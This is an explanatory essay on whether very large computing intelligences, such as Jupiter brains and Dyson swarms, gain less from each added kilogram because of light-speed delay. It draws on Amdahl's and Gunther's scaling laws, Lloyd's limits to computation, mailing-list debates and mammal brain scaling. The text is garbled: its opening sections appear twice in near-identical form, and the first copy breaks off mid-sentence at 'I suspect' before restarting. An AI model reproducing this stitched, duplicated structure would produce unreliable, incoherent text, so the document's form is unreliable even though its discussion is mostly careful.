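# Diminishing returns from more computing matter in very large intelligences

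## What a larger computer gains and what distance costs it

A computer built from more matter can hold more processors and memory, but its parts also sit farther apart, and no signal can travel between them faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second. Inside a desktop machine the delay is trivial. Across a planet, a processor that takes a step every nanosecond (a billionth of a second) completes tens of millions of steps in the time one signal takes to cross. The question is how quickly the benefit of each added kilogram falls as an intelligence grows, and for which kinds of work.

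Computing substrate is matter arranged to compute or store information, and "computronium" is matter arranged to do so as well as physics allows. A Jupiter brain is a single computing structure the size of a planet. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of separate collectors and computers that orbit a star or black hole and run on its energy. Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive or a request takes to be answered.

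Much of this vocabulary comes from the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for transhumanists, who want technology to take humans past their biological limits. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, traced the Jupiter brain to the private version of the list, and most probably to a member named Perry Metzger. The disagreement about its usefulness is nearly as old as the name. Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, held that bigger is better and that microbe-sized posthumans would stand no chance against a Jupiter brain. Mark Grant, quoted in the same message, wondered how fast anyone could think "when light takes nearly a second to cross your brain". (Light crosses Jupiter in just under half a second, so Grant's figure fits a round trip.) The one use Grant allowed for such a brain was running trillions of uploads, minds copied into software,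 in one shared reality.

How much matter a powerful intelligence would want depends partly on how quickly the benefit of extra hardware falls with distance. Most of a planet-sized computer would be wasted if the benefit disappears within a few hundred metres, but if it falls slowly, the intelligence might have reason to use whole planets as raw material. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expected a growing civilisation to need more information processing, and competition among its parts for limited resources to drive expansion until physics or technology stopped it. The question also matters to astronomers, because the size and layout of a very large machine affect what a telescope could detect. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, report on a meeting of about 25 researchers who considered machine intelligences around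 giant black holes. They suggest that latency may matter more than available power in determining whether such an intelligence is one mind or a loose federation.

### Throughput, memory, serial speed and success

"More powerful" can mean at least four things. Throughput is the total number of operations a system performs per second across all its parts. Memory capacity is the number of bits it can store. Serial speed is how fast it can work through a chain of steps when each step needs the previous one's result. Task success is whether it produces a correct or good enough answer in time.

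In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the most that a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre box could do. Energy limits throughput to 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the system's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the whole mass-energy of a kilogram, the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A second kilogram would raise the limit by the same amount, so throughput has no diminishing returns under this bound. The one-litre machine could store at most about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

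Lloyd then imagines compressing the same kilogram until it is about to become a black hole. Throughput stays the same and memory falls to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, a loss of more than 99.9999999 per cent, but a signal can now travel between any two bits in roughly the time of one operation. The compressed machine is better suited to long chains of dependent steps, while the original is better suited to work that splits into many parts or needs a lot of storage. Nobody knows how to build either, but comparing them shows how a change in size alone can improve serial work while reducing memory.

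Throughput can also rise while response time gets worse, even in ordinary machines. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, models processors that share a link as factory machines that share one repairman. In a made-up example, each job needs 9 milliseconds of local work and 1 millisecond on the link, and in the worst case every processor needs the link at the same moment. One processor finishes a job in 10 milliseconds. With a hundred processors, a job takes 9 + 100 = 109 milliseconds because of the queue, but the machine finishes a hundred jobs in that time. Throughput is about 9.2 times as high, and each job takes almost eleven times as long. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user has many jobs to run or needs one answer quickly.

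Curtis and colleagues consider a swarm one parsec (3.26 light-years) in radius around a black hole of ten million solar masses. A radio signal takes about 3.3 years to go from the centre to the edge, while an orbit at that distance takes around 30,000 years. A courier carrying storage drives on such an orbit would be far too slow for asking questions, but it delivers as much data as a one-gigahertz radio channel once its load reaches about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), and more with a larger load.

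Success at a task can level off while the resources used for it keep growing. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated robots that sample a floor of black and white tiles and vote on which colour covers more of it. When the robots do not get in each other's way, the group's accuracy follows Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a group of 101 about 98 per cent. A group of a million collects about ten thousand times as many samples as the group of 101 but can be only about two percentage points more accurate.

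### Falling, zero and negative returns

The marginal return is the extra benefit from the last unit of matter added, and it is the figure to use when deciding whether to add another. The average return is the total benefit divided by the number of units, and it can stay fairly high long after the marginal return has dropped sharply. In the example of the shared link, a hundred processors give 9.2 times the output of one, an average of 0.092 each, but the hundredth processor adds only 0.008.

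People who argue about large minds often slide between three claims: that returns fall, that they reach zero, and that they turn negative. Gunther's formulas keep them apart. Let p be the number of processors and σ the fraction of the work that the system has to do one piece at a time. Amdahl's law, a standard result in parallel computing, then gives the speedup as

p / (1 + σ(p − 1)).

With σ at 0.1, as in the example, the speedup approaches 10 but never reaches it. Each added processor increases the speedup, even the thousandth, but by less than the one before.

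For returns to turn negative, something has to get worse as parts are added. Gunther's candidate is the cost of keeping copies of data consistent between every pair of processors. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of processors, so the formula gains a term:

p / (1 + σ(p − 1) + κp(p − 1)),

where κ measures the cost per pair. This curve has a peak, at p = √((1 − σ)/κ). Keep σ at 0.1 and set κ at one ten-thousandth, which sounds negligible. The peak comes at about 95 processors, with a speedup of 8.4. There the marginal return is zero. Past the peak it is negative, and a thousand processors manage a speedup of 5.0, slightly less than ten of them do. Gunther compares this to Brooks's law in software engineering, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later.

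Much therefore depends on whether a large intelligence would incur κ. Gunther lists parallel text search among the tasks that incur neither penalty, while online reservation systems, in which every part may write to the same records, incur both. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues found both patterns in a single robot task. The robots' accuracy levelled off when nothing impeded them, but peaked and then declined when they physically obstructed each other. A light-speed delay does not necessarily introduce κ, because adding distant parts to a machine need not slow down the rest if those parts can work separately or be switched off.

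There is another assumption buried in Amdahl's law, which is that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's modification lets the job grow with the machine. The speedup becomes σ + (1 − σ)p, and a hundred processors with the same σ of 0.1 now score 90 instead of 9.2. The hardware is identical in both cases. A mind that wants one fixed question answered sooner is in Amdahl's position, and a mind with an endless supply of separate questions is closer to Gustafson's. I suspect

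## What a larger computer gains and what distance costs it

A computer built from more matter can hold more processors and memory, but its parts sit farther apart, and no signal between them can travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The delay is trivial inside a desktop machine. But in the time a signal takes to cross a planet, a processor that takes a step every nanosecond (a billionth of a second) completes tens of millions of steps. The study of diminishing returns from computing matter asks how quickly the benefit of each added kilogram falls as an intelligence grows, and for which kinds of work.

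Computing substrate is matter arranged to compute or store information, and "computronium" is matter arranged to do this as well as physics allows. A Jupiter brain is a single computing structure the size of a planet. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of separate collectors and computers that orbit a star or black hole and run on its energy. Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive or a request takes to be answered.

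Much of this vocabulary comes from the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for transhumanists, who want technology to take humans past their biological limits. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, traced the term "Jupiter brain" to the private version of the list, and most probably to a member named Perry Metzger. The disagreement about such a brain's usefulness is nearly as old as the name. Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, held that bigger is better and that microbe-sized posthumans would stand no chance against a Jupiter brain. The message quotes an objection from Mark Grant, who wondered how fast anyone could think "when light takes nearly a second to cross your brain". (Light crosses Jupiter in just under half a second, so Grant's figure fits a round trip.) Grant did allow one use for a Jupiter brain, running trillions of uploads,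 or minds copied into software, in one shared reality.

How quickly the returns diminish affects how much matter a powerful intelligence would want. If the benefit of a larger computer disappears within a few hundred metres, most of a planet's worth of hardware would be wasted, but if it falls slowly, whole planets could be worth converting into hardware. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expected a growing civilisation to expand until physics or technology stopped it, because it needs more information processing and its parts compete for limited resources. The question also matters to astronomers, because the layout of a very large machine affects what a telescope could detect. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, report on a meeting of about 25 researchers on machine intelligences around giant black holes, and suggest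 that latency may matter more than available power in determining whether such an intelligence is one mind or a loose federation.

### Throughput, memory, serial speed and success

"More powerful" can mean at least four different things. Throughput is the total number of operations a system performs per second across all its parts. Memory capacity is the number of bits it can store. Serial speed is how fast it can work through a chain of steps when each step needs the result of the one before. Success at a task means producing a correct or good enough answer in time.

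Throughput, memory and serial speed obey different physical limits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the limits for a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre box. Throughput is at most 2E/πħ operations per second for a system with energy E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The whole mass-energy of a kilogram allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A second kilogram doubles that maximum, so throughput has no diminishing returns under this bound. The one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store at most about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

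Lloyd then imagines squeezing the same kilogram to the size of a black hole. Throughput does not change. Memory falls to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, less than a trillionth of the larger machine's, but a signal can travel between any two bits in roughly the time of one operation. The smaller machine therefore suits long chains of dependent steps, while the larger one suits work that splits into many parts or needs a lot of storage. Nobody knows how to build either, but comparing them shows the effect of size alone, because both have the same mass and throughput.

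Throughput can also rise while response time gets worse, even in ordinary machines. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, models processors that share a link as factory machines that share one repairman. As a made-up example, suppose each job needs 9 milliseconds of local work and 1 millisecond on the link, and in the worst case every processor asks for the link at the same moment. One processor alone finishes a job in 10 milliseconds. With a hundred processors, queuing for the link raises the time per job to 9 + 100 = 109 milliseconds, but a hundred jobs finish in that time. Output per second rises to about 9.2 times its former level, while each job takes almost eleven times as long. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user has many jobs to finish or one urgent question.

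Curtis and colleagues compare radio with physical delivery of data in a swarm one parsec (3.26 light-years) in radius around a black hole of ten million solar masses. A radio signal takes about 3.3 years to go from the centre to the edge, while an orbit at that distance takes around 30,000 years. A courier carrying storage drives on such an orbit would match the average data rate of a one-gigahertz radio channel with a load of about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) and exceed it with a larger one, but it would be far too slow for asking a question.

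Success at a task can level off while the system doing it keeps growing. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated robots that sample a floor of black and white tiles and vote on which colour covers more of it. When the robots do not get in each other's way, the group's accuracy follows Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a group of 101 about 98 per cent. A group of a million would collect about ten thousand times as many samples as the group of 101, but its accuracy could be only about two percentage points higher.

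### Falling, zero and negative returns

The marginal return is the extra benefit from the last unit of matter added, and the decision whether to add another should depend on it. The average return is the total benefit divided by the number of units, and it can stay fairly high long after the marginal return has fallen sharply. In the example of the shared link, a hundred processors give 9.2 times the output of one, an average of 0.092 each, but the hundredth processor adds only 0.008.

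People who argue about large minds often slide between three claims: that returns fall, that they reach zero, and that they turn negative. Gunther's formulas keep them apart. Let p be the number of processors and σ the fraction of the work that the system has to do one piece at a time. Amdahl's law, a standard result in parallel computing, then gives the speedup as

p / (1 + σ(p − 1)).

With σ at 0.1, as in the example, the speedup approaches 10 but never reaches it. Each added processor increases the speedup by less than the one before, and the gain approaches zero but stays positive.

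For returns to turn negative, something has to get worse as the parts multiply. Gunther's candidate is the cost of keeping copies of data consistent between every pair of processors. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of processors, so the formula gains a term:

p / (1 + σ(p − 1) + κp(p − 1)),

where κ measures the cost per pair. This curve has a peak, at p = √((1 − σ)/κ). Keep σ at 0.1 and set κ at one ten-thousandth, which sounds negligible. The peak comes at about 95 processors, with a speedup of 8.4. There the marginal return is zero. Past the peak it is negative, and a thousand processors manage a speedup of 5.0, slightly less than ten of them do. Gunther compares this to Brooks's law in software engineering, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later.

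So it matters a good deal whether a large intelligence would incur κ. Gunther lists parallel text search among the tasks with neither kind of overhead, while online reservation systems, in which every part may write to the same records, have both. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues found that, in one task, accuracy levelled off when the robots moved freely but peaked and then declined when they physically obstructed each other. A light-speed delay does not automatically contribute to κ, because the distant parts of a machine need not slow down the rest if they can do separate work or sit idle.

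Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's modification lets the job grow with the machine. The speedup becomes σ + (1 − σ)p, so a hundred processors with the same σ of 0.1 give a speedup of about 90 instead of 9.2. Amdahl's law applies to a mind that wants one fixed question answered sooner, but Gustafson's version fits better if the mind has an endless supply of separate questions.

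### The delay ratio

Sandberg's review accounts for distance, which these formulas omit, by including communication delays among four physical factors that limit very large information processors. The other three are the density of processors and memory, the speed of each element, and the supply of energy. Density and speed both have limits, so past some point a single processor can't be made more powerful, and growth has to come from many processors working in parallel. Spreading these processors out lengthens communication delays, which matter more as the processors get faster. A compact machine is easier to power but harder to cool. *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message from the same circle of enthusiasts, describes a point at which shielding and cooling take away more capacity than the shorter paths add. Sandberg sets aside the limits of software, such as the difficulty of the problems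 themselves, but warns that they might be harder barriers than the physical ones.

To compare delays across systems of very different sizes, Sandberg uses a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × step time).

S is the number of local processing steps that go by while a signal crosses the system. In a human brain, signals travel at around 100 metres per second over about 0.1 metres, and a neuron's cycle lasts about a millisecond, so S is about 1. Sandberg estimated S at 0.01 to 0.001 for a microprocessor of 1999 and about 3 for the Internet of 1999. The Internet figure is uncertain because Sandberg gives a size of 1,000 kilometres but no step time. S is near 3 only if a step lasts a millisecond, and with nanosecond steps it would be over three million. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later blog post, gives about 0.3 for a chip, assuming nanosecond cycles and signals at a tenth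 of the speed of light.

For signals at light speed and steps of one nanosecond, S is simply the last column of this table.

| System | Distance across | Light-crossing time | Nanosecond steps in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 cm | 0.033 nanoseconds | 0.03 |
| Earth | 12,742 km | 0.0425 seconds | 42.5 million |
| Earth's orbit | 299 million km | 16.6 minutes | 1 trillion |
| Sphere one parsec in radius | 6.5 light-years | 6.5 years | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

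These are times from one side to the other. Two points picked at random inside a solid sphere are on average about half that distance apart, and waiting for a reply doubles the time.

The step time matters as much as the distance, and it is easy to lose track of. John K. Clark, another participant in the mailing-list argument, worked out that light travels three million times faster than signals in the brain, so a brain using light could be 600 miles wide and still have a human brain's crossing time. Clark added that it would think three million times faster than a person. That can be true of work done inside small regions. It can't be true of any thought that needs the two sides to confer, because their messages take as long as they ever did. Speed up the local steps three million times and S goes from about 1 to a few million. Going the other way, a planet-sized machine that wanted to keep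 S near 1 would have to run at about 25 steps per second, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*

Lloyd uses nearly the same ratio as S to measure how parallel a computer is, and the litre-sized machine scores about 10¹⁰. A high S is not a defect in itself, because how much harm the delay does depends on the job. In Sandberg's examples, an e-mail can arrive a minute late without harm, but a frame of video cannot. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), communication and synchronisation (bringing separated parts to an agreed state before they go on) hold back many parallel computations, with web search and multimedia processing as exceptions.

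Delay also grows more slowly than mass. At constant density, the width of a solid sphere rises with the cube root of its mass, so a signal takes ten times as long to cross a sphere with a thousand times the mass. A Dyson swarm lacks this advantage because it is mostly empty space.

People have drawn three different conclusions from this physics. Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, holds that minds which think very fast will have to stay small for their parts to stay in communication. Sandberg conjectures that a well-organised mind could grow very large and stay useful if quick local parts did most of the computing under slower central ones. The third view is that acquiring matter is worthwhile even when returns fall steeply, as long as the last kilogram is worth more than the resources used to acquire it. This view owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument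 that almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources.

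## The case for small, compact minds

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson, who took part in the mailing-list discussions that gave rise to the idea of the Jupiter brain, describes long-standing misgivings about making one mind out of many separated computing nodes. A mind that spans a large distance is always partly out of date, because signals take time to travel between its parts. The faster the parts think, the more thinking they do before those signals arrive.

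Henson expects uploaded people to run as fast as their hardware allows. Quick thinking impresses others, including potential mates, so everyone who speeds up gives the rest a reason to follow. He puts the brain's effective clock rate at about 200 steps per second, so a million-fold speed-up needs only 200 megahertz, which is slow for an ordinary processor. At that speed, a reply from the Moon takes about a month of subjective time, and a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit takes about 63 years. (Henson gives two months and 2,169 years, but these are arithmetic errors.) He doubts that a single society could hold together with a two-thousand-year delay, but an ageless mind might tolerate a delay of 63 years.

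Henson's stricter test is whether members of a community can hold a conversation. If people will tolerate a pause of two subjective seconds before a reply, a community running a million times faster than humans can be at most 300 metres across. He imagines its members spread in a single layer over a sphere of that width, each in hardware the size of a coffee cup, with the sphere sunk in the deep ocean for cooling. Every tenfold increase in speed divides the width by ten and the population by a hundred.

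| Speed-up | Greatest width | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 km | 2.8 billion |
| 1 million | 300 m | 28 million |
| 10 million | 30 m | 280,000 |
| 100 million | 3 m | 2,800 |

These limits apply to a community whose members want to chat. The parts of a single mind presumably need to exchange messages much more often than once every two seconds, so a mind would have to be even smaller.

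Jacob Cannell argues for compact minds in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on LessWrong. Cannell imagines brain-like hardware that runs at 100 gigahertz and needs a hundred cycles to do what a human brain does in a second. It would think a billion times faster than a person and live through about 30 years each second. Cannell concludes that the core of such a mind would have to fit in a desktop computer's case if it is to make decisions from one shared body of knowledge. The limit is tighter than Cannell thought, because light travels 3 millimetres per cycle at 100 gigahertz, not the 3 centimetres given in the essay. Light would therefore take a hundred cycles to cross a box 30 centimetres wide. Signals cross the human brain in about one of its cycles, and a core that matched this would be only 3 millimetres wide.

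Cannell does allow the mind a larger store of knowledge outside the core, which it could consult after a delay. Moving data in and out would be slow too. Cannell reckons that all the transatlantic fibre of 2011 could carry a mind of 10¹⁴ bytes in about ten seconds, which is about 300 subjective years at this speed. So Cannell expects complexity to grow inwards, into smaller and faster machinery, and holds that physics rules out Jupiter brains. Given the choice between a planet-sized computer and one ten billion times smaller, Cannell thinks the smaller would probably be better. (If the comparison is by volume, the smaller one would still be about six kilometres across.)

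Part of the case depends on how waiting would feel to a fast mind. Commenters under Cannell's essay objected that such a mind need not be impatient, because it could sleep through slow events or weigh the future by how long it expects to live rather than by how many thoughts fit into a day. That objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the engineering argument.

### How large a synchronised machine can be

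Suppose every part of a machine has to hear from every other part before it takes its next step. In a sphere of radius R, the two farthest points are 2R apart, so a signal between them takes at least 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. The signal has to arrive within the step time t, which gives

R ≤ ct/2.

If a part has to send a request and get an answer within the same step, the signal crosses twice and the limit is R ≤ ct/4.

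Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a machine with nanosecond steps can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres if signals must cross it in each step, or 7.5 centimetres if it must also wait for replies. A planet-sized machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres would need 0.04 seconds per step, which gives the 25 steps per second in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* Waiting for replies would halve that rate. If a calculation has a billion sequential steps, each needing results from the whole machine, the 15-centimetre machine would finish in one second and the planet-sized one in about fifteen months.

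The formula ties a machine's size to its speed, but it doesn't imply that smaller is better. A machine with a clock a tenth as fast can be ten times as wide, with room for a thousand times as many parts of the same kind. Each part runs at a tenth of the speed, so total throughput is a hundred times higher. The smaller machine is better for long chains of dependent steps and for answers needed at once, but the larger one gets more done on nearly all other work.

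The advantage of smaller components is less ambiguous. An element of radius r can't act as a unit in less time than light takes to cross it, roughly r/c, and about 1/r³ such elements fit into a unit of volume. A unit of volume can therefore perform at most roughly c/r⁴ operations per second. Halving the radius makes room for eight times as many elements, each able to run twice as fast, so the limit rises sixteenfold. This supports Cannell's idea of inward growth, at least until the elements get so small that heat, quantum effects and cosmic rays cause too many errors.

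Defenders of very large minds reply that the limit on R does not apply to a machine if only small regions of it stay synchronized.

### Squeezing a computer without losing operations

Shrinking a computer doesn't always reduce its throughput, so a compact mind can gain speed without doing less computation in total. The kilogram computer that Lloyd imagines compressing keeps its throughput because energy limits how fast each operation can run. An operation driven by energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds. If a computer's total energy E is divided equally among N logic gates, each gate gets E/N and works at 1/N of the rate that one gate with all the energy would reach. The combined rate is therefore the same regardless of the number of gates or the volume they occupy.

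Squeezing a machine reduces its memory, because the same energy in a smaller space has fewer distinguishable states. Lloyd's estimate for the one-litre machine treats its contents as hot radiation, in which case memory varies with the fourth root of the volume. If the machine is squeezed to a tenth of its width, memory drops to about 18 per cent and a signal crosses in a tenth of the time. The delay ratio, which compares that crossing time with the time a bit takes to flip, improves only by a factor of about 1.8, because the same number of operations now falls on fewer bits and each bit flips 5.6 times as often.

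Delay stops mattering only at the black-hole limit, where, in Lloyd's account, the computation becomes entirely serial. A kilogram of matter compressed to that limit would have a radius of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, roughly two trillionths of a proton's radius.

No known technology could compress matter into a black hole, and physicists don't have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to know whether a black hole can compute at all. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for at most 10³² operations. The uncompressed one-litre computer is also out of reach. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at several hundred million degrees, and removing its errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

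A computer made of ordinary atoms can use little of its energy for computing, because nearly all of it stays locked up in the mass of its particles. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter with a bit on each atomic nucleus could still do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But solids are very hard to squeeze, so making such a machine smaller mostly means using less matter, and its operations per second fall in proportion. Lloyd's result therefore implies that no law forces a large energy budget to occupy a large space, but not that a desktop-sized mind made of atoms could match the throughput of a planet made of the same atoms.

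A computer can also gain serial speed by concentrating its energy in a few gates. Lloyd considers both compact computers and those with unevenly distributed energy better suited to serial work. A large computer could presumably have a fast core of this kind and use the rest of its matter for storage and parallel work, much as the mind Cannell describes has a store outside its core.

### Deciding sooner than a rival

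A compact mind may do less computing in total than a larger one and still win if it acts first. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considers machine agents that compete without full information about one another. Takahashi argues that when these agents control similar amounts of matter and energy, an effective way to get ahead is to predict the others' actions and the consequences faster than they can. The distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond as a unit, so however much hardware it owns, it can use only a limited amount within a given response time.

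A fast rival is also hard to predict from far away, because the prediction has to reach further ahead than the rival's reaction time and the signal delay between the two. If the rival is as far away as the Moon, news of its last move takes 1.3 seconds to arrive, and a countermove takes another 1.3 seconds to get there. A useful prediction therefore has to cover at least 2.6 seconds, during which a machine that takes one step per nanosecond can take 2.6 billion steps.

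Financial markets already have a contest of this kind. Henson quotes figures in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* showing that high-frequency firms made up 2 per cent of the roughly 20,000 trading firms in the United States but accounted for nearly three-quarters of all trades. Some moved their computers into buildings in Lower Manhattan to be near the point where the internet's cables enter the city, because a trading program five microseconds behind its competitors loses. Light travels only 1.5 kilometres in that time. This is good evidence that location can matter more than processing power when the first to act wins. It is weaker evidence for keeping minds small, because a firm can keep its trading program near the exchange and do its slower research anywhere.

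Takahashi concludes that an agent would need overwhelming superiority, rather than a slight lead in speed, to be sure of an advantage. The computation needed for many prediction problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the benefit of computing power grows only with its logarithm. If each added variable doubles the work, an agent with a thousand times the computing power can handle only about ten more variables.

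The same arithmetic limits the large rival. A thousand times as much hardware adds only ten variables, even if none of it is lost to delay, and the extra hardware takes up space. When foresight requires this much computation, more hardware helps little and distance is a serious handicap, so the conditions are close to ideal for a compact mind. But its sensors and machinery must be nearby, or it will have to wait for them as a large mind would. A large agent can also station copies of itself near the action in advance, although the copies will take longer to agree with one another.

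### Whether delay stopped mammal brains from growing

Cannell also appeals to evolution. Humans, elephants and whales evolved large brains separately, and Cannell puts all three at roughly 100 to 200 billion neurons, after which growth slowed and stopped. Extra brain tissue would raise a human's food needs by a much larger proportion than a whale's. Cannell therefore suspects that slow nerve signals set the limit, since food should not have stopped whale brains from growing.

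The brains are less alike than this suggests. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, an elephant's about 5 and a sperm whale's about 8. The brains in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* run from 0.08 to nearly 1,600 cubic centimetres, so they differ 19,000-fold in volume and about 27-fold in width. If there is a common ceiling, it is on the number of neurons rather than on size, and the two are only loosely related. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* compares the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer and its underlying wiring, in rodents and primates. Cortical volume rises with the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates, so a cortex with ten times the neurons is about 45 times as large in a rodent but only about 9 times as large in a primate. A limit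 set by distance would therefore stop rodents at a much lower number of neurons than primates.

Signal delay affects how large brains are built. Nerve signals travel along fibres called axons, many of which are insulated by a sheath of myelin. According to *The brain timewise*, a signal's speed in an insulated axon is proportional to the axon's diameter. To cross a brain twice as wide in the same time, such an axon has to be twice as thick as well as twice as long, so it fills eight times the volume. The larger brain also has eight times the volume, so it has room for only as many of these fast fibres as before, and none to serve additional neurons. A brain might therefore gain nothing from growing if it kept all its long connections equally fast.

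Mammals compromise by thickening a few fibres. *The brain timewise* reports that the shortest signalling time between the brain's two halves stays below 5 milliseconds in all mammals, whatever their brain size. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most fibres are about as thin in large brains as in small ones, but large brains add a small number of thick ones. The thickest found measured 9 micrometres in humans and 6.5 in a macaque monkey.

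Researchers seem to disagree about whether larger brains make up for the longer distances their signals travel. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* notes that the frequencies of brain activity are often independent of brain size, and attributes this to thicker and better-insulated axons. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* holds that the thickening does not fully compensate for the longer crossing time. Both can be right if the fastest axons compensate fully but most axons, which are thinner, do not.

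Wiring also takes up more space as brains grow. The cortex consists of grey matter, which holds the neurons and their local circuits, and white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions. Zhang and Sejnowski proposed in 2000 that white matter grows faster than grey as brains get larger. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* describes this rule as a universal scaling law, but *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* analysed several groups of mammals and found no single relationship that holds across them. In 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found that white matter rises with grey matter to the power 1.18 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30), so ten times the grey matter comes with about 15 times the white.

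The white-matter figures show diminishing returns, at least in primates, since each increase in processing tissue needs a larger increase in cabling. But they measure the volume of the cables, which burdens an animal whether or not signals arrive late. The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, so the need for food alone could have kept it from growing larger. Birth is another obstacle, and *The brain timewise* points out that if every axon were thick enough to keep accurate timing, the brain would be too large to deliver.

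Cannell uses whales to try to rule out the energy explanation, and they do count against it as the only explanation. But evolution doesn't add tissue just because an animal has the energy to support it, and whales might have had no use for more neurons. The studies of axons and white matter compare how the brains of living species are built. They don't establish that any lineage stopped evolving larger brains, or that delay was the reason. I would treat the analogy as weak support for a size limit and good support for the claim that delay changes a brain's design.

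Large brains may have adapted to slow internal links, which challenges the case for compact minds. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* suggests that slow links between the halves of large brains may have favoured specialisation, with each half handling different work. Estimated lags between the halves of a human brain run from 3 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the fibre. A neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so the slowest messages arrive hundreds of cycles late, yet the person still has one mind.

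## The case for very large minds that run at several speeds

The limit R ≤ ct/2 applies only to parts that must exchange signals before every step. A mind could avoid this limit if small regions ran quickly on their own and exchanged messages with the rest only occasionally. Sandberg thinks the human brain already works this way. The brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, but people can react quickly because fast low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour, and slower high-level systems intervene only to regulate them. People tend to credit their conscious minds with things the lower levels did several hundred milliseconds earlier, and their minds feel unified despite the delays.

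Sandberg conjectures that more levels would allow much larger minds that still have unity at the top. He estimates that even a mind no faster than a human one could spread over 30,000 kilometres before light delay slowed it down.

The size limit still holds within each level, but a slower level can be wider. Suppose each level takes steps a thousand times as long as the level below it.

| Time per step | Greatest radius | Comparable size |
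|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | a desktop computer |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | a stadium |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | a large asteroid |
| 1 second | 150,000 km | twice Jupiter's radius |
| 17 minutes | 150 million km | Earth's orbit |
| 12 days | 150 billion km | 33 times Neptune's distance from the Sun |
| 32 years | 16 light-years | the nearest few dozen stars |

Making the mind a thousand times wider takes only one more level, but that new top level runs a thousand times slower than the old one.

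Neuroscience gives this picture some support. According to *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, the brain's primary sensory areas respond over tens of milliseconds, while higher-level association areas take hundreds of milliseconds or longer, which lets them combine information over time. But slow regions do not always direct thought. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* reports timescales up to five times longer in the midbrain and hindbrain, which help control movement and breathing, than in the forebrain. The brain shows that fast and slow parts can make up one mind. But the cortical speeds differ by a factor of ten or somewhat more, while the levels in the table differ by a factor of 10¹⁸, so the conjecture goes far beyond this evidence.

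### Dividing the work

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described when this sort of layering works. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect one another only weakly. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the overall state of the other parts.

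Simon's example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but only thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach about the same temperature in a few hours, while the rooms take days to match one another. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures throughout the building will change.

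Delay does little harm to a top level that needs only one reading per region, because it has little data to collect and the readings change so slowly that an old one is still nearly right. The same delay would ruin a top level that had to track every cubicle during the first hour. Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were a tiny share of all conceivable systems but common in nature, so the case for large minds rests partly on the hope that their problems resemble natural systems.

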